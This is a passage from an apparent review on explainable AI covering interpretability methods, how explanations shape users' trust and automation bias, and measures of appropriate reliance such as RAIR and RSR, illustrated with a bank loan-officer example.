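Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One of its techniques, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher copies the state at one layer and word position in the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state carried enough information to change the answer.

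Recent surveys classify mechanistic interpretability in incompatible ways. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as global explanation, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a third level alongside local and global. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies mechanistic tools as post-hoc methods, on the grounds that they rely on approximations rather than the model's own computation. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists post-hoc and mechanistic work as separate dimensions.

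Mechanistic interpretability is hard to classify partly because it is a research programme with many kinds of result. The Colosseum experiment is local, since it concerns one answer to one prompt, whereas an account of what a component does across thousands of prompts is global. The label "post hoc" doesn't cover everything either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents mechanistic interpretability as one approach within interpretability, and its survey includes methods for training networks that are easier to read from the start. The older split by Gilpin and colleagues works fairly well, because reading off what a layer contains concerns representation, and patching the layer to see what the model uses concerns processing.

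A list of active components in layer 20 fits less well into the Scorecard, because its mechanisms level is for general descriptions of the kind a user might read in a manual. Such a list would mean nothing to most loan officers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes how to make complex mechanisms understandable to non-experts among its open questions.

Lincroft and colleagues tried to do so with a browser tool in which users can patch a model by dragging words from one grid to another. They first held a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students on a related technique that displays a model's intermediate states as words. Nine of the ten who completed the tutorial found signs of interesting behaviour on their own prompts, but one was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions." The researchers then tested the finished tool on 61 non-experts,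 comparing it with an existing tool that teaches how language models are built. Of the 32 who used the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the other. The comparison of what the two groups had learned was inconclusive. People without training can evidently explore a model's internals, which is the sort of activity Hoffman's group recommends, but it remains unclear whether doing so improves their understanding.

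### Reasons that a language model writes itself

The reasons a language model writes for its own output can contain almost anything, so they could fit nearly any level of the Scorecard and answer any of the users' questions. An assistant at the bank, for example, might name the most important input, describe a past borrower or say what would have changed its advice. In method-based schemes, the classification depends on when the model writes the reasons. Reasons that an officer requests after the recommendation are post hoc, while a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, is not.

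The older category closest to models that explain themselves is Gilpin and colleagues' explanation-producing systems, some of which learned to write explanations from large sets of human examples. Surveys of language models have not yet agreed on a newer category. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* lists "self-generated rationales" among the topics that explanation research must now address. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats the design of a model's intermediate reasoning as a way to make the model more interpretable. Barez and colleagues use the term "introspective interpretability" for models that interpret themselves, and discuss how to validate what such models report.

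Gilpin (2020), in slides also titled *Explaining Explanations*, lists different tests for different categories. Explanations of processing can be tested for completeness, meaning how accurately they describe the model's operation. Explanation-producing systems can be tested through human evaluation and the detection of biases. But human readers can judge only whether the assistant's reasons are clear and plausible, not whether they are faithful.

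### One taxonomy or several

Emamirad and colleagues argue for a single taxonomy for both developers and end users. They object that most surveys are organised around methods and so mean little to non-experts. They instead treat explainable AI as a system of connected parts, including the method, the user's knowledge and the field of application. Mueller and colleagues had also found that the existing taxonomies overlapped enough to be combined. With a shared vocabulary, a loan officer could ask for an explanation in terms an engineer would recognise.

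A single set of categories would be awkward, though, because questions and methods don't correspond one to one. In Liao and colleagues' mapping, seven of the nine methods can answer "why" in at least some cases, and rules extracted from a model can help with four different questions. A taxonomy organised by question would list those rules in four places, and one organised by method would split the answers to "why" across seven entries. Users and engineers also need different distinctions. An engineer has to know whether a method requires access to the model's internals, but this doesn't matter to an officer reading the chart. The officer may want to know whether a similar borrower repaid, and the categories "post hoc" and "model-agnostic" don't help with that question.

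It seems better to keep several schemes and link them. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) uses a guide that matches questions with techniques as a "boundary object" that designers and engineers can share when they work together. The SHAP chart could then keep all its labels: post hoc, model-agnostic and local for the engineer, an answer to "why" for the designer, and a feature attribution for the applicant. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends that researchers also state who their work is for and which decisions it should support. For the bank, that would mean stating whether the chart is meant to help an officer catch bad advice or an applicant reapply.

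The links between users' questions and explanation methods can be wrong. Four other experts reviewed Liao and colleagues' mapping, but Jin and colleagues object that there was no evidence from users that the methods answer the questions they are matched with. An officer who asks why the system recommended refusal may get a chart labelled "why" and still be unable to tell whether the advice is good.

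## How explanations produce well-placed or misplaced trust

A chart of a model's inputs may lead a loan officer to trust the model more, even if the officer can't tell from the chart whether the model's advice is good. Human factors researchers studied how people come to trust machines, and how that trust goes wrong, long before such charts existed.

### What trust in a machine rests on

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how people deal with automation, as it affects how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir pursued this idea in the 1980s. According to Lee and See, laboratory studies by Muir and others showed that researchers can measure trust in a machine consistently, and that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Lee and See also cite Muir for the idea of calibrated trust.

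In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways reliance fails. Misuse means relying on automation while unknowingly breaking an assumption it depends on, and disuse means rejecting automation that could have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The two terms are close to over-reliance and under-reliance, but misuse emphasizes the broken assumption rather than the wrong answer. A bank that used a model fitted to personal loans to assess small businesses would arguably be misusing it even when the advice happened to be right.

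According to Lee and See, people base trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, such as how often the lending model has been right. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation, such as how the model weighs debt against income. Purpose is what its designers built it for. People also infer one kind from another, so a loan officer who sees a good record may assume the method is sound, or vice versa. Trust tends to be stable when it is based on several kinds of information and fragile when it is based on only one.

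Most explanations of AI outputs give information about process, or how the system works. Lee and See expect people to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. A loan officer who learns that debt counted for more than income may find this sensible and conclude that the model is usually right, even though the model may have no input for other relevant facts, such as an applicant's sale of a house.

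Trust can also be right on average but too coarse to be useful. Suppose the model's advice is correct for 76 of 80 salaried applicants (95 percent) and 14 of 20 self-employed ones (70 percent). An officer who expects it to be correct for 90 of the 100 has calibrated trust. But if the officer's trust barely drops for self-employed applicants, it has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that a large change in the machine's ability produces only a small change in trust. An officer whose trust had better resolution would re-examine the 20 self-employed applications, which include six of the model's ten mistakes.

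Lee and See add specificity, which describes what part of the system a person trusts and when. An officer might trust the system's estimates of default but not the interest rates it suggests, or trust the estimates less in a recession, when old loans are a poor guide to new ones. A chart of inputs looks much the same for a salaried and a self-employed applicant, so it does little by itself to improve resolution or specificity.

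Hoffman treats trusting as a process that continues for as long as someone uses a system, and distinguishes justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust, by whether the person has good grounds for them. One user can hold all four attitudes at once, about different things the system does. An officer who trusts a model's estimates because computers don't get tired has unjustified trust, even if the model is right nine times out of ten. An officer who doubts its estimates for self-employed people after seeing several of those estimates prove wrong has justified mistrust. Peters and Scharlau argue that, because AI models can err, people's ability to distrust a particular decision deserves as much study as their trust.

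### When a reason for errors raises trust too far

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) showed that an explanation can produce unjustified trust. In three experiments, students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. This explanation increased both their trust and their reliance, even when these were unwarranted.

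The same explanation was therefore useful with a good aid and harmful with a bad one. This complicates the suggestion by Hoffman's group that diagnoses of failures might be the most powerful kind of explanation, because knowing why an aid makes errors doesn't necessarily help people spot them. From the diagnosis about house sales, an officer at least learns what to ask applicants. An officer who hears only that no model can foresee every change in a borrower's life can use that to excuse any mistake, but it doesn't help the officer catch mistakes.

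Users' first impressions of a system also affect how much they rely on it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Nourani and colleagues with 116 participants. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations made people more confident in themselves without correcting either impression. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study with 234 participants, reports a similar problem with a debugging exercise in which people critically examined an AI system's performance. The exercise was meant to help them judge when to rely on the system, but it only made them rely on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early.

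Less reliance is not always better. According to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance with diagnostic aids typically falls short of the best possible because people tend to underuse them, and people use them less efficiently as the aids become more useful. An explanation that simply raised trust could help, but it would also raise trust in the aid's wrong answers.

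### Explanations as signs of competence

An explanation can raise users' trust even if they don't take in its content. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in an AI's recommendations, and one in which it did so regardless of the explanation's quality. Users may infer that a system able to give reasons must be competent. This inference has some merit when applied to a colleague, since a person who doesn't understand a case usually struggles to explain it. But a program that draws a bar chart to explain every decision also draws one when the decision is wrong, so the presence of the chart is not evidence of competence.

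Researchers can test for this effect with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with the help of AI recommendations that came with no explanation, a placebo, or one of two real kinds of explanation. When the AI was wrong, very simple explanations with little information misled them more than detailed ones did.

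Adding detail does not reliably prevent misplaced trust, because users can mistake length for quality. Romeo and Conti describe a completeness bias, in which longer explanations seem more plausible. They also note that visual explanations can strengthen misplaced trust by appearing to confirm what viewers already believe. Fluency may have a similar effect, especially in text from language models, which can read as smoothly when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

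A reader can also mistake following an explanation for understanding the system. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Trying to explain something, such as how a zipper works, can expose the illusion. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that this effect extends to other topics, so that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

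None of that research concerned AI, but it suggests why reading an explanation and producing one might have opposite effects. An officer who simply accepts a chart never has to find out whether they could predict the next estimate. Asking the officer to explain the model might dispel the illusion. But if the resulting modesty is as general as it was with zippers and snow, it would lower the officer's confidence overall, not just in the estimates that deserve doubt.

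A little knowledge of AI may lead people to rely on it too much. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 participants, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid its advice when classifying aircraft. Those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately. Romeo and Conti, who review the experiment, attribute the overreliance in the middle group to people overestimating what they know.

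### Automation bias under workload

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Some researchers treat complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system, as a separate problem, while others think both come from the same processes of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably for simplicity.

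Wrong suggestions from an automated system can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. More experienced radiologists made fewer errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level. Bond and colleagues found that wrong automated diagnoses also reduced accuracy among 30 physicians reading heart traces, from 85 to 42 percent for cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 percent for the others.

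Workload makes automation bias more likely. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that the harder it is to verify that an automatic system is working, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. High accuracy makes this worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Explanations are meant to reduce the load on users, but they can add to it. In hiring experiments with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations raised cognitive load and made the information harder to process. Designers have to weigh this against the risk seen in the experiment with psychiatrists, that an explanation containing too little can mislead.

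A trusting disposition does not reliably predict carelessness. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53 percent of an automatic system's failures, while low scorers detected 19 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

Some researchers doubt that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on whether to renew teachers' contracts, people followed an algorithm's advice selectively, more readily when it matched their stereotypes, such as when it gave a low score to a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name. Studies of 124 police officers and of 114 people making mental health diagnoses also found that participants mainly accepted advice that agreed with their own judgement. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain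 why radiologists in another experiment rated an AI's advice as poor and relied on it anyway. People may both defer to AI and favour advice that confirms their views, and explanations might strengthen either tendency. For example, an officer who already suspects people with large debts will find a chart that shows debt as the reason for the AI's advice especially convincing.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make systems more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that professional experience is the most dependable protection. Their review covers 19,774 participants, but it doesn't pool the results into an overall estimate, and it excludes conference proceedings, where much of the research on human–computer interaction appears. Its search used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so it may have missed studies that examined the same behaviour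 under another name and found few problems.

### The cost of checking

Getting people to check an AI's recommendations seems to help. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked more when they knew that the AI could be wrong. Stressing that they were responsible for the outcome made no significant difference.

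Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of a correct answer. If an AI is right four times out of five, someone who always follows it gives up a fifth of the possible reward. Perfect checking is then worth 10 cents a task when a correct answer pays 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it pays 1 cent. If the AI is right 99 times out of 100, checking is worth only half a cent even when a correct answer pays 50 cents. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

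They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the experiments it was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people were in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

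In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, because people could solve the maze about as easily as they could check the path. In medium-sized mazes, the results were too uncertain to show a reduction. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. They were also more accurate in an exploratory analysis.

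The format of the explanation also affected over-reliance. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance in medium and large mazes was higher than with highlighting and no different from having no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation raises trust just by being present. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, but that figure comes from 15 people who each saw about three wrong suggestions.

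The remaining experiments looked at benefits and preferences. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They were also willing to give up 17 more credits out of 100 for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. These choices fit the cost-benefit account well, although part of the appeal of an explanation may be that it saves work.

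The maze experiments show what is possible under favourable conditions, because every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could see, a path through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such ideal explanations, and that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. A loan officer studying a SHAP chart, for example, might find no comparably obvious sign of an error.

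### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They measure this help by complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Problems like the maze suit this kind of help because a solution is hard to find but quick to check.

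Explanations that let people verify an AI's answers can help even when the AI is usually wrong. In one example, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone can accept those answers and classify the other images unaided, which raises their accuracy to 82 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). Someone who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent.

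Whether users can verify an AI's answer from its explanation depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly verify the answer. Highlighting is less helpful when an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, because the reader may never reach the last line, where the reviewer calls the film terrible. An explanation also doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its answer to be useful for verification. A made-up route through a maze is still a good check if it reaches the exit, but an accurate list of a model's thousands of weights is useless for judging one answer.

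Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 experimental results. Explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. The team did not achieve this in 21 of the other 24. It did in the remaining three, but people did as well with just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking but less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also include the maze study, whose main tests compared people given explanations with people given only suggestions, not with people working alone.

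Lending is a harder test because nobody can verify, when deciding on a loan, whether the applicant will default. Fok and Weld point out that of two borrowers with identical applications, one may repay and the other default. Their table includes experiments on lending, pretrial detention, reoffending and income, and none of these experiments produced complementary performance, though all of them used explanations that showed the importance of each input.

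Even so, an explanation could help without verifying anything. The chart can't prove that the applicant will repay, but it gives an officer who knows about the house sale a reason to doubt the estimate. Fok and Weld agree that this can happen, for instance when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare. An AI often makes a bad decision for a credible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer or have to start from scratch.

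Whether the house sale is an exception to the rule depends on what counts as verification. It is an exception if verification means establishing that an answer is correct. If verification includes any evidence that bears on whether the answer is correct, the rule covers the house sale but is close to a truism, that explanations help when they are informative. Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident, but reply that most research on explanation has had other aims, such as describing the AI's reasoning faithfully.

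Outside knowledge may matter more than the chart in such cases. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Dikmen and Burns asked 40 university students to evaluate loans with an AI's help. Students who also received information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. The sample was small, but these students used knowledge of the subject to question the advice, roughly as the officer does with the house sale.

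People who know where an AI is weak can also outperform it without verifying any single answer. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by strategy, meaning that people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the officer would judge 80 percent of salaried applicants and 80 percent of self-employed applicants correctly. By following the model for the 80 salaried applicants and deciding alone on the 20 self-employed ones, the officer would get 92 right (76 + 16), compared with 90 for the model and 80 for the officer alone. But the officer has to know that the model is weak on self-employed applicants, which a chart about one applicant doesn't show.

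## Measuring trust and appropriate reliance

A bank might show its loan officers a chart explaining each recommendation from an AI model. To find out whether the chart helps, the bank could ask the officers what they think of it, test what they have learned about the model, or record which recommendations they follow. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The scales and tests of Hoffman's group

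Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman put together instruments for all three purposes in their 2018 paper on metrics. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published a journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, in 2023. Their working hypothesis is that good, satisfying explanations give users a sound mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing this hypothesis requires a separate measure for each step.

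| Measure | How researchers collect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not build the system answer yes or no | Is the explanation detailed enough? |
| Satisfaction scale | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 | "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool |
| Mental-model tests | Users predict, draw or explain | What will the system do with this new case, and why? |
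| Curiosity checklist | Users who request an explanation tick their reasons | "I want to understand what the AI will do next" |
| Trust scale | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 | "I am wary of the [tool]" |
| Performance | Researchers record results | Correct decisions, or the number of cases a user needs to reach a set standard |

The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale cover nearly the same qualities, such as completeness and usefulness. But outside researchers can fill in the checklist before anyone has used the system, while users fill in the scale after working with it. An explanation that researchers consider clear and complete may still leave a user, such as a loan officer, unsatisfied.

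Tests of mental models take more work. In one, ShadowBox Lite, people list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. Researchers can also break a user's account of the system into separate statements and count how many of an expert's statements it includes. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one test because the results don't always agree. They cite a study in which people's diagrams of a system didn't indicate how well they predicted it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

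Hoffman and colleagues measure curiosity partly because explanations can suppress it, for instance by overwhelming people with detail, and so leave a flawed mental model in place.

The satisfaction scale has the most evidence. At a DARPA meeting, 35 researchers and practitioners judged whether each draft item was essential, and Hoffman's group dropped one that many found confusing. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related items (1 is the maximum), was 0.86. But people can answer consistently even if the items measure something other than satisfaction, such as how pleasant the explanation was to read.

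In a test of whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly false. The published scale has eight items worth at most 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, so the raters apparently used a different version.

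The trust scale has less support. Hoffman and colleagues infer its reliability from its overlap with older scales and report no test of the new one. Some items also fit badly with the aim of appropriate trust. One reads, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." An officer who knows that the model is wrong in one case out of ten should disagree, and would get a lower trust score despite having an accurate view. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement as people gain experience, to see whether their trust moves towards an appropriate level. This is useful, but researchers still have to determine separately what level is appropriate.

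Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful performance measure might be how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt the system. This choice is odd given how wary they are of persuasion, and they admit that many users may adopt a system based on shallow explanations.

### Problems with the instruments

The trust scale takes its "wary" item from an older questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, the most commonly used measure of trust in AI. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested that questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, but the ratings fitted two dimensions better. A person could therefore score high on both, and a single total that combines "I am wary" with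 seven favourable statements would hide this.

Scharowski and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check whether the reworded version still measures the same thing.

Prediction tests have other weaknesses. In *Position*, Dodge and Burnett (2020) describe their own experiment, in which people predicted an AI's next action at 14 points, choosing from four options each time. At some points nearly everyone was right, even without an explanation, and at others hardly anyone was right, even with one. Predictions at these points can't show which explanation is better. Participants also had little chance to learn how the AI behaved, because they saw those 14 decisions in a two-hour session, while the AI had trained on 30,000 rounds.

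Researchers who inspect explanations themselves can cover far more cases than study participants can. One system that Dodge worked on explained its predictions of reoffending by citing similar people from its training data. In one case, it predicted that a person would reoffend but reported that only 2 of the 8 similar people had done so, which is evidence against the prediction. A participant who sees only a few explanations may never come across one like this, but a researcher can generate thousands and count how many have this problem.

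Suppose a designer then changes the wording so that the system mentions only the similar people who did reoffend. This removes the contradictions, but also the user's warning that the prediction is doubtful. Dodge and Burnett think most people would call this a worse explanation, but point out that existing checklists can't measure how much worse. Users who never saw the original might be more satisfied with the new one.

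### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do with advice. Most use a two-step design taken from research on human advisers, in which a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two answers to define a pair of measures:

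- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A RAIR below 1 means there was some under-reliance, and an RSR below 1 means there was some over-reliance.

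Suppose loan officers judge 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The model is right about 90 of them and an officer working alone is right about 80. They are both right about 70, only the model is right about 20, and only the officer is right about 10. One group of officers sees the model's recommendations alone, and an equally skilled group also sees an explanation. When the model agrees with their first answer, the officers keep it. In the 30 cases of disagreement, the results are:

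| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong, model right: officer switches | 14 of 20 (RAIR 0.70) | 17 of 20 (RAIR 0.85) |
| Officer right, model wrong: officer holds firm | 4 of 10 (RSR 0.40) | 3 of 10 (RSR 0.30) |
| Correct final answers | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The explanation reduces under-reliance from six cases to three but increases over-reliance from six cases to seven, so correct answers rise from 18 to 20. Whether the bank gains depends on what the mistakes cost. If the extra case of over-reliance is a large loan that the borrower never repays, it could cost more than the bank saves by avoiding three smaller mistakes.

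Counting the 70 cases in which both were right, the explanation raises the officers' total from 88 to 90. But the model gets 90 right by itself, so the officers are now only as accurate as someone who accepts every recommendation. To beat the model, they would have to reject wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. Without the explanation, they reject wrong advice 4 times and right advice 6 times. With it, they reject each 3 times.

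### What agreement and trust scores hide

Simpler measures of behaviour can't show this pattern. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. With the explanation, officers switch in 24 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, and agreement rises from 90 to 94 percent.

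A much better explanation could produce the same two figures. If officers accepted all 20 pieces of right advice and only 4 of the 10 pieces of wrong advice, they would again switch 24 times but get 96 applications right instead of 90. Accuracy alone doesn't show how reliance changed, either. If RAIR had stayed at 0.70 and RSR had risen to 0.60, the officers would also have reached 90, but because they relied less on wrong advice.

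Counting how often people end up following correct advice is also misleading. Without the explanation, officers do so in 84 of 90 cases, or 93 percent. But in 70 of those cases, the model's advice matched what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they don't show whether the advice had any influence.

Self-reported trust is no better at separating the two kinds of error. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was 39 percent with the highlights and 30 percent without, a difference on the border of statistical significance. RSR was 69 percent with the highlights and 72 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out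 of 7, so a researcher using only a questionnaire would have seen no sign that the highlights had any effect.

In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They tended to accept more correct advice but also more wrong advice, so a rise in trust can accompany both better and worse decisions. The task was unusual, however, because people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time and the researchers had selected the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

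Trust scores don't predict behaviour very closely either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Other experiments have found results like those in the bank example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with ranges of about 0 to 33 percent for the difference in RAIR and 1 to 25 percent for the difference in RSR.

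*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanations made people follow advice more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent). When most of the advice is right, following it more often can raise a single overall score even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

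### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers don't agree on what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured it through behaviour and found 22. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the AI's advice with the person's final answer without accounting for what the person first thought. Another ten used RAIR and RSR, and two took a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

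The views differ most when the person and the AI are both wrong. Suppose an officer decides to refuse an applicant who would have repaid, the model also recommends refusal, and the officer sticks to the decision. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance. RAIR and RSR exclude it, because the officer would have made the same mistake alone. The dominance view calls it "detrimental reliance". Confusingly, it uses "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which raises RAIR. Two researchers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from the same data.

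Researchers also disagree about whether appropriate reliance is a matter of degree. Schemmer and colleagues treat RAIR and RSR as matters of degree, but say that people have achieved appropriate reliance only if the team outperforms both the person and the AI, which is called complementary performance. By that standard, neither the officers in the bank example nor the participants in the hotel experiment achieved it. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to score 1 on both measures, because some of an AI's errors are random and leave no sign that a person could detect.

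The evidence on how to improve reliance is mixed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found a positive effect from what they tested, five found a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect. Designs that made people think harder about the advice tended to help, while explanations based on features or examples mostly made no difference. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and some of the negative results concern factors that designers wouldn't introduce deliberately, such as a harder task.

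Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. This limits what they can show about loan officers. A novice who has never assessed a loan wouldn't think to ask about a house sale, so is less likely to use an explanation to catch an error. But professionals have habits and time pressures that an online experiment doesn't reproduce.

### Artificial procedures and proxy tasks

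Twenty of the studies in the review used the two-step design. This design is artificial because a loan officer would normally see the model's recommendation along with the application. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes the task. People have already thought about the question when they see the advice, and they may stick to their first answer, which could explain why RAIR was so low in the hotel experiment. Other research suggests that making people decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. If so, the two-step design reduces the over-reliance it is meant to measure, and officers who see the recommendation straight away may over-rely more than such experiments indicate.

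Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead collecting answers from people working without AI and using them to estimate each participant's first answer. This would keep the task natural, but researchers would be guessing the first answers.

The two-step design can also miss learning. If an explanation teaches officers something about lending that improves their first answers, the cases they now get right unaided no longer count towards RAIR. RAIR could then stay the same or even fall if the remaining cases are the hard ones.

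A proxy task stands in for the decision that a system is supposed to support. The usual one is to predict what the AI will do, as in some of the Hoffman group's tests of mental models. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with a real decision. In both cases people saw photographs of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

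In the proxy task, 183 people were told how much fat was in each meal and predicted whether the AI would classify it as exceeding a given percentage. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5). In the real task, people had to judge the fat content themselves, but the 65 who saw explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44).

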